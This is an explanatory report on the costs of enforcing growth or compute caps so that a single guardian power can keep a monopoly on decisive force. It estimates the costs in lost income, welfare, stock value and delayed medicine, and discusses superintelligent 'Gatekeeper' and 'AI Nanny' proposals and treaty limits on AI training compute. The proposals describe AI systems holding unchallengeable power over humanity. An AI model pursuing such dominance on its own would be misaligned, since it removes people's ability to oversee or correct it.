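# The long-run costs of capping growth to protect a single guardian power

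## Who would cap growth, and why?

A growth cap is an enforced limit on wealth, technology, or compute, the processing power available to train and run AI systems. Governments have limited particular technologies before, mostly weapons. Some proposals for surviving the coming century go much further and would give one agency, perhaps a superintelligent machine, a lasting monopoly on decisive power, so that nobody else could start a ruinous war, release an engineered plague or build an AI beyond human control. To stay stronger than everyone else, the agency might have to slow their growth, which would hold back incomes, medicine and science for as long as the cap lasted.

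### The singleton and its minimal form

The basic term is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not specify who or what holds these powers. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads until everyone enforces it on everyone else.

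A singleton does not have to govern much. Bostrom remarked that a superintelligent one might be "virtually undetectable" in daily life, enforcing only background conditions such as basic security. On this view, a singleton need not be rigid and keep expanding its remit like a large human bureaucracy, though some might.

A minimal singleton uses its power only to prevent catastrophes and rivals, and leaves everything else alone. It could still tax people and redraw borders, but it refrains. Its exclusive hold on decisive power, kept for this purpose, is a protective monopoly. The catastrophes that matter most are existential ones, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

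The essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* comes close to this design. An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The night-watchman image comes from the political philosopher Robert Nozick, whose night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does little else. The ASI would do the same among nations, stopping invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of comparably powerful AIs that do not share its aims, while national police still handled ordinary murders.

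Bostrom saw coordination as the main attraction of a singleton, since it could end arms races that separate states cannot end by themselves. The main danger is that everything would depend on one power. Today a state that stagnates may lose people to its neighbours, copy their inventions or fall to a stronger competitor, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours or competitors. A foolish economic policy in one country eventually makes it fall visibly behind others, whereas a worldwide growth cap would leave no other country to compare with.

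### From monopoly to cap

The argument that a protective monopoly needs a growth cap runs roughly as follows.

1. The guardian can prevent catastrophes because it is much stronger than anyone who might cause one.
2. Its protection therefore depends on its lead over others, and not on its strength alone.
3. People can turn wealth and compute into strength, by buying weapons, research or more capable AI.
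4. If wealth and compute elsewhere grow without limit and the guardian does not keep pace, somebody will eventually be able to challenge it.
5. A guardian that means to protect the world indefinitely must then limit that growth.

Suppose the guardian starts a thousand times stronger than its strongest rival and then stops growing, while the rival's strength rises in proportion to its economy. National output has doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At that rate, the rival would catch up in about 300 years, since ten doublings multiply strength by 1,024. If AI cut the doubling time to one year, the rival would catch up in ten years. Strength surely does not track output this neatly, but any fixed lead will eventually disappear if more output always brings more strength.

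Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a scenario in which a country gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's phrase for a lead big enough to allow world domination, without attacking anybody. This could happen because, once machines can do all the work, an economy can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. In Forethought's simple model, a country with starting output Y₀ has output Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so bigger economies grow faster. If two countries are isolated and one starts with twice the output of the other, the smaller has not quite doubled its output by the time the larger has grown tenfold, and the larger then produces eleven times as much as the smaller.

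Trade and copying weaken the result. Countries that trade grow together, so Forethought concludes that a country seeking to dominate needs more than half of world output, alone or in a bloc. The more serious obstacle is that laggards can copy what leaders had to invent. A leader could probably outgrow the world only by working hard to keep its technology from spreading, and Forethought is unsure whether any country would do so. A guardian's lead might therefore widen without any cap, or copying might erode a lead that looked safe.

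*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines arms-control devices that would be built into AI chips and let states prove to one another how they use the chips. States could use these devices to keep their AI capabilities in balance, for instance by capping total data-center compute. But the guarantee could become insufficient if the states' technology and economic strength came to diverge greatly. Limiting compute may not be enough if a richer state can use its wealth to get around the limit.

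A guardian might not need to cap growth to keep its monopoly, since it could outgrow its rivals or ban only a few specific capabilities. This report covers what follows if a cap is needed.

### The Gatekeeper and the AI Nanny

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures with advanced AI in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In one of them, a superintelligent AI called the Gatekeeper aims to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Helper robots with slightly subhuman intelligence are common in this future, and some people have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

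The Gatekeeper enforces only one prohibition, but that prohibition probably blocks much else. If the most advanced science needs minds better than ours, or leads to the means of building them, then a ban on one kind of machine closes off most of what a civilisation might later discover. Humanity would survive but stagnate permanently, never reaching the technology it could have reached. Some philosophers count this as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

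The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed a more generous guardian. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes a machine about as much smarter than humans as humans are than apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It is meant to hold off the Singularity, the point at which AI-driven change becomes radically fast and unpredictable, and limit change to a gentler "Surge" while people work out what kind of future they want.

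Two of the Nanny's built-in goals together amount to a cap on growth. It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job, and it has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. Because it can improve only slowly, it has to hold back whatever could overtake it. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) defines an AI Nanny as a global control system that does not improve itself. The machine in the night-watchman essay, by contrast, has a duty to keep improving so that it can safely let others build more capable systems, and it may earn resources in the world economy to pay for this. Whether a guardian needs a fixed cap thus depends a good deal on whether its designers are willing to let it grow.

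The Nanny would do more than a strictly minimal guardian. It must help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water, housing and computers, which would partly make up for what people lose through the restraint on technology. It must also cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary, and whether a guardian would meet such a deadline is a separate problem.

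The deadline follows from Goertzel's five premises. Four are empirical: halting technological advance is impractical; ever smaller groups can do ever greater damage; people are losing the ability to monitor these developments; and a Nanny is easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good Singularity straight away. The fifth is a value judgment, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable. Without it, Goertzel would have little reason to insist on a handover. The Gatekeeper imposes the kind of constraint that Goertzel considers undesirable.

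### A ban by treaty

States could also impose a cap without putting a machine in charge. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft, modelled partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The best-known current proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, and that the world must therefore ban its development.

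They acknowledge that this has drawbacks. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's website, they propose that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. They also want to ban research. They concede that "something would be lost" but would rather hamper a few interesting projects than set the limit too high. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they accept that member states might have to use military force against a country that pressed ahead. They write that eighty years of delay "might well be enough".

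MIRI's technical governance team has turned the idea into a draft agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while it builds a model. The main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
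| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Must sit in monitored facilities |

The draft would cap further training of existing models at a lower level, 10²³ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). By 2025, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the ban begins. The draft would therefore keep new training well below the frontier, the most advanced technology reached anywhere so far, but people could still use existing models. Self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and other narrow applications would remain legal.

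That leniency depends on how dangerous existing systems are. *The Closing Window* (2026), which analyses a regime of this type, would permit their use on the ground that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers train a dangerous system before the ban begins, governments would also have to police small clusters able to run it, so delaying the ban makes the cap broader.

The drafts differ on duration. Scher and colleagues describe restrictions lasting "potentially decades" and would lift them when conditions allow, for example once alignment research (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) has a years-long record of success. An annotated version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, provides for "unlimited duration", with a review every three years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a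 fixed initial period, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for resuming development.

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would initially run the governing council, each with a veto, and any member could leave on 12 months' notice. This would not be a singleton, because no agency would stand above the two countries and either could end the arrangement. To smaller countries, the difference from a singleton may feel slight. The annotated draft requires a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and leaves it open to sabotage or attack if it then tries to build superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues had called a United Nations agency with such powers functionally equivalent to a world government designed to contain AI.

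### What a cap could limit

Compute is the easiest of the three targets to count. Advanced chips are expensive, specialised and made in few places. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the world has around 200 chip factories and note that restricting such inputs would have significant economic consequences. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a worldwide pause in the production of new AI compute as an option, a much less targeted measure than a limit on single training runs.

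A compute cap usually grows into a broader cap on technology, though, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. Their draft therefore also restricts research on training methods and more efficient chips. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that limiting a rival's compute sustains a lasting gap only for capabilities where ever-better performance remains valuable; for others, it only delays the rival.

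Wealth is the crudest target, and none of these treaty drafts caps it. It is listed here because of the argument from monopoly. If rich economies can eventually buy or reinvent whatever a guardian withholds, limits on chips and research may not protect the guardian's lead, and it would have to restrain income directly.

A cap can also be either a ceiling on the level, like the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a limit on the rate of growth, such as letting total compute rise by no more than a few percent a year. A ceiling may have no effect until people reach it, but after that the gap between the capped level and what growth would have reached widens every year. A rate limit takes effect as soon as growth would exceed it, but still lets the level rise. If the guardian doesn't grow, only a ceiling protects its lead forever. In the earlier example, holding rivals to 1 percent growth a year would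 make the thousandfold lead last about 700 years instead of 300. If the guardian does grow, a rate limit is enough as long as it is no higher than the guardian's own growth rate.

### Growth rates, discounting and the value of being richer

Estimating the cost of any of these caps requires three quantities. The first is the growth rate, the percentage by which output or income rises each year. Because each year's growth builds on the last, small differences in the rate lead to large differences in output over time. An economy that grows at about 2.3 percent a year doubles every 30 years and becomes ten times larger in a century.

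The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a calculation reduces the weight of later benefits. At 2 percent, a benefit that arrives in 100 years counts about 14 percent as much as the same benefit today. Some people discount because they care less about what happens later, while others expect later generations to be richer or think there is some chance that nobody will be around to enjoy the benefit. A cap does most of its economic damage far in the future, so the choice of rate can decide whether the damage looks vast or trivial.

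The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In the standard formula, an extra dollar is worth 1/c^γ to someone who consumes c. When γ is 1, the logarithmic case, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich the person is, so growth never stops being worth having. When γ is above 1, well-being from consumption has an upper bound. If γ is 2, the next doubling of a person's consumption adds half the well-being that unlimited growth could add.

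## How much prosperity would a cap forgo?

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The table shows the percentage by which three caps would each leave income below its level if that growth continued. A ten-year delay stops growth for a decade, after which it resumes at 2 percent without catching up. A rate limit halves growth to 1 percent a year. A ceiling holds income at today's level permanently.

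| Cap | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Growth halved to 1% | 9% | 39% | 63% |
| Ceiling at today's level | 18% | 63% | 86% |

Without a cap, income grows 2 percent a year and reaches 7.2 times today's level after a century (1.02¹⁰⁰). At 1 percent growth it reaches 2.7 times today's level, and under the ceiling it is unchanged. The ten-year delay lowers income by 18 percent at every later date, because people always have the income they would otherwise have had ten years earlier, and ten years of 2 percent growth multiplies income by 1.22.

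All these costs would be higher if the economy would have grown faster without a cap. If AI would have pushed growth to 30 percent a year, a ceiling would leave income 86 percent lower than it would otherwise have been in less than eight years.

### Converting lost income into welfare

An 86 percent loss matters less if the people who bear it would have been very rich, or if later losses count for less. Economists account for both by converting a loss into an equivalent cut in consumption. Barlevy (2003) recounts in *The Cost of Business Cycles under Endogenous Growth* that Robert Lucas used this method in 1987 to ask what share of each year's consumption a person would give up for faster growth. For a growth cap, we can divide consumption at every date on the growing path by the same number, D, chosen to make that path exactly as good as one without growth. A larger D means that growth was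 worth more.

Set today's consumption to 1 and let it grow continuously at rate g, so that it reaches e^(gt) after t years. Well-being in year t gets a weight of e^(−ρt), where ρ (rho) is the discount rate. With logarithmic utility, the growing path divided by D gives well-being of gt − ln D in year t. Adding this up over all future years, with the weights, gives

g/ρ² − (ln D)/ρ

The path without growth gives ln 1 = 0 every year, so its total is zero. The two totals are equal when ln D = g/ρ, or **D = exp(g/ρ)**.

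When γ is 2, utility is −1/c. Dividing consumption on the growing path by D gives utility of −D·e^(−gt) in year t and a weighted total of −D/(ρ+g). The path without growth gives −1 every year and a weighted total of −1/ρ. Setting the two totals equal gives **D = (ρ+g)/ρ**.

The same method works for the other two caps. With g at 2 percent, the divisors are:

| Cap | γ = 1, ρ = 1% | γ = 1, ρ = 3% | γ = 2, ρ = 1% | γ = 2, ρ = 3% |
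|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Growth halved to 1% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling at today's level | 7.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

A divisor of 7.4 is as bad as losing 86 percent of consumption at every date from now on, and a divisor of 1.7 is as bad as losing 40 percent.

The curvature of utility, γ, affects the cost of a permanent ceiling much more than the cost of a ten-year delay. With logarithmic utility, the second century of growth adds as much well-being as the first. When γ is 2, the first century adds 86 percent of the well-being that unlimited growth could add, and the second adds only another 12 percent. A permanent ceiling forgoes growth in all later centuries, so its cost depends on how much well-being that growth would add. The ten-year delay takes roughly the same percentage from people at almost every date, so its divisor hardly depends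 on γ or ρ.

The discount rate ρ applies to well-being rather than money. Because γ already accounts for later generations being richer, ρ should reflect only the other reasons for discounting. The average date, weighted by the discount factor, is 1/ρ years ahead, or 100 years at 1 percent and 33 years at 3 percent. With logarithmic utility, the growing path is worth the same as receiving that year's income every year.

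Published figures vary for the same reasons. Barlevy reports Lucas's finding that a consumer with logarithmic utility would give up as much as 20 percent of consumption every year for one extra percentage point of growth. The formula above gives about 20 percent when the discount rate is near 5 percent, but 63 percent when it is 1 percent. Cohen (2000), in *A Quantitative Defense of Stabilization Policy*, allowed γ to exceed 1 and found faster growth to be worth only a quarter as much as Lucas did.

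### The price of one slower year

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy supposes that American income per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for a single year and then returns to 2 percent. Output per person is about $90,000, so the extra tenth of a point is worth $90 per person each year. For 340 million Americans, over the 25 years that the average one has left to work, this comes to $765 billion. Clancy also assumes that medicine advances 5 percent faster during that year, which adds 1.8 days to each life. At $282,000 per year of life, those days are worth another $479 billion.

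The arithmetic is right, and the total is $1.24 trillion. Clancy does not discount the later benefits, but also holds the gain at $90 although it would grow with income. These two simplifications roughly cancel out, and at a discount rate of 2 percent they do so exactly. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) describes the fuller model behind Clancy's online calculator. The model projects incomes and lifespans over 300 years and calculates how much cash, paid out today, would leave people equally well off. With its default settings, it also gives $1.2 trillion.

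More than a third of the total comes from longer life, so the total is quite sensitive to the value placed on a year of life. Clancy used the lowest value in an official range that goes up to $1.5 million.

The extra growth Clancy considers is a twentieth of a normal year's progress. If losses scale in proportion, one full year without progress would cost Americans about $25 trillion, including $15 trillion in lost income. By comparison, the American economy produces about $31 trillion a year.

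### How a compute cap slows growth

A ceiling on income stops growth directly, while a cap on compute affects growth through technology. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. Firms switch a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes in later years, as machines improve at the task faster than people would have.

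Jones and Tonetti then estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Productivity actually grew about 1.2 percent a year, so by 2023 it would have been roughly half its actual level. Better machines alone could not make up for this because tasks depend on one another, which creates bottlenecks that economists call weak links. For example, a factory that makes parts instantly still has to wait for someone to assemble them.

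The estimate is preliminary and depends on an unusual measurement, for which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks each industry had automated. A different assumption about how easily tasks can replace one another lowers the loss to 57 percent. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the method can establish a speed advantage for machines of only 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6, and little of the result is certain.

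A compute cap would slow growth in two ways. Machines would take over fewer tasks from people, because the AI models capable of doing them would not exist. Research would also produce fewer ideas, because fewer of its tasks would be automated. In the model, these effects reinforce each other, since automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, offers experimental evidence on the first effect. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks from their professions, using one of 13 AI models or none. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of the improvement to more training compute and the rest to better algorithms. A cap on compute alone would therefore forgo a little over half of these gains. A treaty that also restricts research on training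 methods, as MIRI's draft does, would forgo most of the rest.

Merali estimates that continued scaling could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. Ordinary growth adds about as much in ten years, so blocking that scaling for a decade would forgo roughly as much prosperity as a ten-year delay in growth. The estimate may be low because participants in the study used plain chat windows, and the models helped much less with tasks that required several steps and outside tools. Newer AI agents handle those tasks far better.

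### What would survive

Much of AI's benefit does not require larger models. In Merali's experiment, access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, and a cap that left existing models in use would preserve that gain. People could also build better software around those models and reorganise their firms to use them. Data centers that had been training new models could run existing ones more cheaply. A worldwide halt to chip production would be harsher, because running models also requires chips.

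Existing technology also takes a long time to spread. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that businesses took about 40 years to adopt electricity and 20 to adopt computers. In May 2026, American census data showed AI use below 10 percent in most sectors. Poorer countries could keep adopting what richer ones already have. A compute cap might therefore reduce growth only modestly in its first decade or two. But spreading a fixed technology brings a one-time gain. Once everyone who can use today's models does so, further growth has to come from something new.

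### What AI might add to growth

Forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. Another economist, Anton Korinek, has published scenarios in which output grows by 18 percent a year. These yearly rates differ more than 200-fold. AI Frontiers puts the gap at 25-fold, but it compares Korinek's yearly rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total.

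The cost of a compute cap varies just as widely. A cap that removed 0.07 percentage points of growth would leave income 7 percent lower after a century, while one that removed 30 points would leave it 92 percent lower after ten years.

AI Frontiers traces the disagreement to three assumptions.

- **Which tasks AI can do.** Acemoglu expects AI to master tasks with a clear measure of success, such as transcribing audio, but not those that depend heavily on context, such as teaching a class. Korinek sees no such wall and expects models to work their way up from easier tasks to harder ones.
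- **How fast the economy can absorb it.** The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects licensing, liability and habit to hold the gain to about half a point a year. The bank Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points, because investors pay for whatever earns a return.
- **Whether AI can do research.** If it can, the number of researchers grows with compute instead of population, and growth itself accelerates. If it cannot, AI makes the world richer once and growth then returns to its old rate.

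The low forecasts look weakest on the first point. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these forecasts consider only what models such as GPT-4 could do, and later models can do far more.

The better argument for modest growth is that tasks AI cannot do would act as weak links, holding back total output. Jones and Tonetti show that if AI could perfectly do tasks making up a share s of the economy, at no cost, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace another. They put all the cognitive work that people do at a third of the economy. Automating it this way would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple output if σ is 0.75. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns.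 If the whole economy comes to automate as fast as the computer industry has, and machines eventually take over every task, simulated income goes to infinity around 2060.

Most economists expect something near the lower end. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected 3.5 percent growth by 2050, and AI experts expected 5.3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates in a companion article on the survey that growth of 3.5 instead of 2.5 percent would make the American economy 25 percent larger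 by 2050. A cap that prevented this extra growth would forgo a fifth of output in 2050.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive, so more impressive models may not settle the disagreement. Peter McCluskey, an investor, accepts much of the reasoning about weak links but expects them to stop limiting growth sooner. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), on his blog Bayesian Investor, he predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case.

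Even under a modest forecast for AI, some caps would forgo considerable prosperity. American growth stayed near 2 percent through electrification, antibiotics and a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that the economy needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. The estimate for a freeze in 1950 supports that reading over the alternative, that great inventions make little difference to growth. If AI is the next in this series of inventions, a cap would forgo part of the ordinary 2 percent as well as any acceleration. A broad freeze on technology would forgo most of that 2 percent.

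The timing of AI's gains and harms makes a temporary cap easier to justify. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. The harms might come sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

### A two-year pause and the stock market

McCluskey has also estimated what investors would lose. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), published in May, imagines that governments come to regard AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that an international agency enforces drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. The main assumptions are:

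- The pause slows progress in AI capabilities to a fifth of its normal speed and cuts spending on training by 90 percent.
- Afterwards, regulators let AI improve at half the speed it would have had without them.
- Without a pause, markets would expect economic growth to rise to 30 percent a year by 2040.
- Interest rates in 2029 are about 7 percent with the pause and 11 percent without it.
- Robotics continues almost undisturbed.

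In the median case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 27.8 percent immediately and is still down 17.6 percent after a year. The immediate loss is about $20 trillion. Leading AI laboratories lose 69 percent of their value and chipmakers lose 56 percent. Companies outside AI lose 12 percent at first but are down less than 1 percent after a year.

| Assumption | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
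|---|---|
| AI matters less to growth, and most of its value comes from existing models | 18.9% |
| Median case | 27.8% |
| AI dominates growth, and most of its value needs new models | 35.9% |
| Pause lasts one year | 27.5% |
| Pause lasts four years | 29.6% |

McCluskey calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and anyone who expects growth of 2.5 or 3.5 percent should expect a much smaller fall. The length of the pause hardly matters, probably because of the regulation that follows it. By 2040, yearly AI revenue is $26 trillion instead of $200 trillion, and nearly all of that gap develops after the pause ends. McCluskey has in effect modelled a short pause followed by a lasting rate limit, and investors would be pricing in the rate limit.

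Share prices, however, are a poor measure of what people lose, because they reflect the profits that shareholders expect. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2 percent of the social value of their innovations. Human Progress' *Doomslayer July 2026* (2026) uses this figure to argue that Amazon has created some $13.8 trillion of value. If the same share holds for AI, most of the loss would fall on customers and would not show up in share prices.

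Prices can also overstate the loss. Some of the missing profit would have come from replacing workers, who would keep their wages under a pause. McCluskey also expects a brief overreaction as nervous investors sell and lenders call in loans. But a pause lowers interest rates, which makes distant profits worth more today and props up share prices even though the economy is growing more slowly. This may partly explain the near-complete recovery of companies outside AI, which does not mean that their customers or employees have lost nothing.

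Output is a better guide than share prices, but it is also incomplete. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *A new measure of wealth and growth in a digital economy* describes concern that measured output is tracking consumers' welfare less closely. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives the older example of George Washington, who was among the richest Americans of his time but could not have bought antibiotics or an air conditioner at any price. A cap on technology would likewise deprive even the richest people of things not yet invented.

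### Does more growth still make lives better?

Everything so far assumes that people benefit from getting richer. Post-growth economists doubt this for wealthy countries. O'Neill and colleagues argue that extra income does not significantly improve well-being once people have met their needs, and that economic activity remains closely tied to energy and material use. They would aim for "enough for all" within the planet's limits. If they are right, a cap might forgo very little prosperity in rich countries.

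The evidence on income and happiness is less favourable to a cap. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above an income of about $75,000, although people's overall rating of their lives kept rising. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth used reports that people made on their phones throughout the day and found that mood kept rising well beyond that income. In 2023, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers and concluded that the levelling-off occurs only among the least happy people. For most others, happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income. This resembles the case in which γ is 1, where a permanent ceiling does the most harm.

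But these studies compare richer and poorer people at one time, whereas a cap would hold everyone back together. Richard Easterlin argued from the 1970s onward that rising national income does little for average happiness over the long run, perhaps because people judge their income against their neighbours'. A worldwide cap would leave those comparisons largely unchanged. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers dispute Easterlin's finding and report that average life satisfaction tends to rise as countries grow richer. If much of the benefit of income is relative, the consumption equivalents above are too high, possibly by a lot.

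The case that people already have enough is much weaker for the world as a whole. Bradley, Leung and Smit (2026), of the consultancy McKinsey, calculate in *Fortune* that giving everyone a Swiss standard of living would take more than eight times today's world output. Reaching that level at 2 percent growth would take over a century. Under a cap, it would never happen, however fairly governments shared output. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) adds the political point that societies solve their problems more easily when resources are growing than when every gain for one group is a loss for another.

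The ecological objection to growth applies whether or not growth makes people happier. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, the limits within which they consider the Earth safe to live on. They expect efficiency gains to help only a little, because people consume more when production gets cheaper. Explosive growth could therefore be an environmental catastrophe. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a model in which AI raises productivity and automates tasks.

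If such limits would end growth anyway, a cap forgoes less than the earlier tables suggest. For example, if growth would have stopped after 50 years without a cap, the cap leaves income 63 percent lower a century from now, instead of 86 percent. But a guardian's cap is a clumsy way to protect the environment. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resources, which limit the damage directly and still allow people to invent cleaner ways of living. A cap on compute or technology could leave the world dependent on today's methods of producing energy and food.

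## How many lives would delayed science and medicine cost?

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this figure to argue that forgoing superintelligence also has a death toll. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can either risk an operation or live with a small daily chance of a fatal attack. Of these deaths, a growth cap would account for those that the blocked discoveries would have prevented.

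Each day 170,000 people die, or 62 million a year. The table shows what happens if a cap delays an advance by one year, assuming each person the advance would have saved loses ten years of life.

| Cut in mortality | Extra deaths | Life-years lost | A cut of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 6.2 million | Ending malaria |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 62 million | Preventing six in ten cancer deaths |
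| 50% | 31 million | 310 million | Ending cancer, heart disease and strokes |

A single good vaccine could produce the effect in the 1 percent row. The 10 percent row would take several major breakthroughs, and the 50 percent row would probably take treatments for ageing itself. All three rows assume that everyone who could benefit gets the treatment, though not all at once. If the benefits would have built up over 20 years, a one-year delay causes as many deaths as it would if they had arrived all at once, but the deaths are spread over those 20 years.

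A ten-year delay would cause ten times as many deaths as a one-year delay. For a permanent ceiling, life expectancy is a better measure than deaths, since everyone dies eventually. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles with roughly every eight years of age, so halving the risk at every age would give people about eight more years of life. A 10 percent cut would give them about 14 months, and a 1 percent cut about six weeks. Bostrom envisions medicine that would keep everyone's risk at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 90 percent below today's average.

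A compute cap would delay only the advances that need more capable AI, and nobody has measured what share of medical progress that is. If new medicine would cut mortality by 10 percent and a quarter of that reduction depended on such AI, a one-year delay would lead to about 1.6 million more deaths, compared with 6.2 million if the whole reduction depended on it.

### What medical advances have been worth

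In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel valued extra years of life at each age, based on what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce their risk of dying. By their estimate, the increase in life expectancy since 1900 was worth more than $1.2 million to the typical American in 2000. A permanent 1 percent fall in cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion. Delaying that fall by a year would lose only the first year's benefit, or about $15 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent.

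Covid-19 vaccines give a more direct measure of how many people could die if a medical advance arrived a year late. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of infection and immunity to official Covid death counts from 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. The estimate rises to 19.8 million if the model is fitted to excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), because many countries' official counts missed Covid deaths.

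If the vaccines had come a year later, most of those people would presumably have died. But Watson and colleagues assume that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, and longer lockdowns would surely have saved some of them. A later Stanford study produced a far lower estimate, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.0 million deaths over the whole period, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. The estimates for these vaccines alone range from about 4 to 32 percent of a normal year's deaths.

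Most new drugs do much less. In *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, Stewart and colleagues (2018) took 27 trials in which a cancer drug lengthened survival and multiplied each gain by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. The median gain was 0.31 years, just under four months, and the median loss from each year of delay was 79,920 life-years worldwide per drug. It would take almost eighty such drugs to match the 1 percent row of the table.

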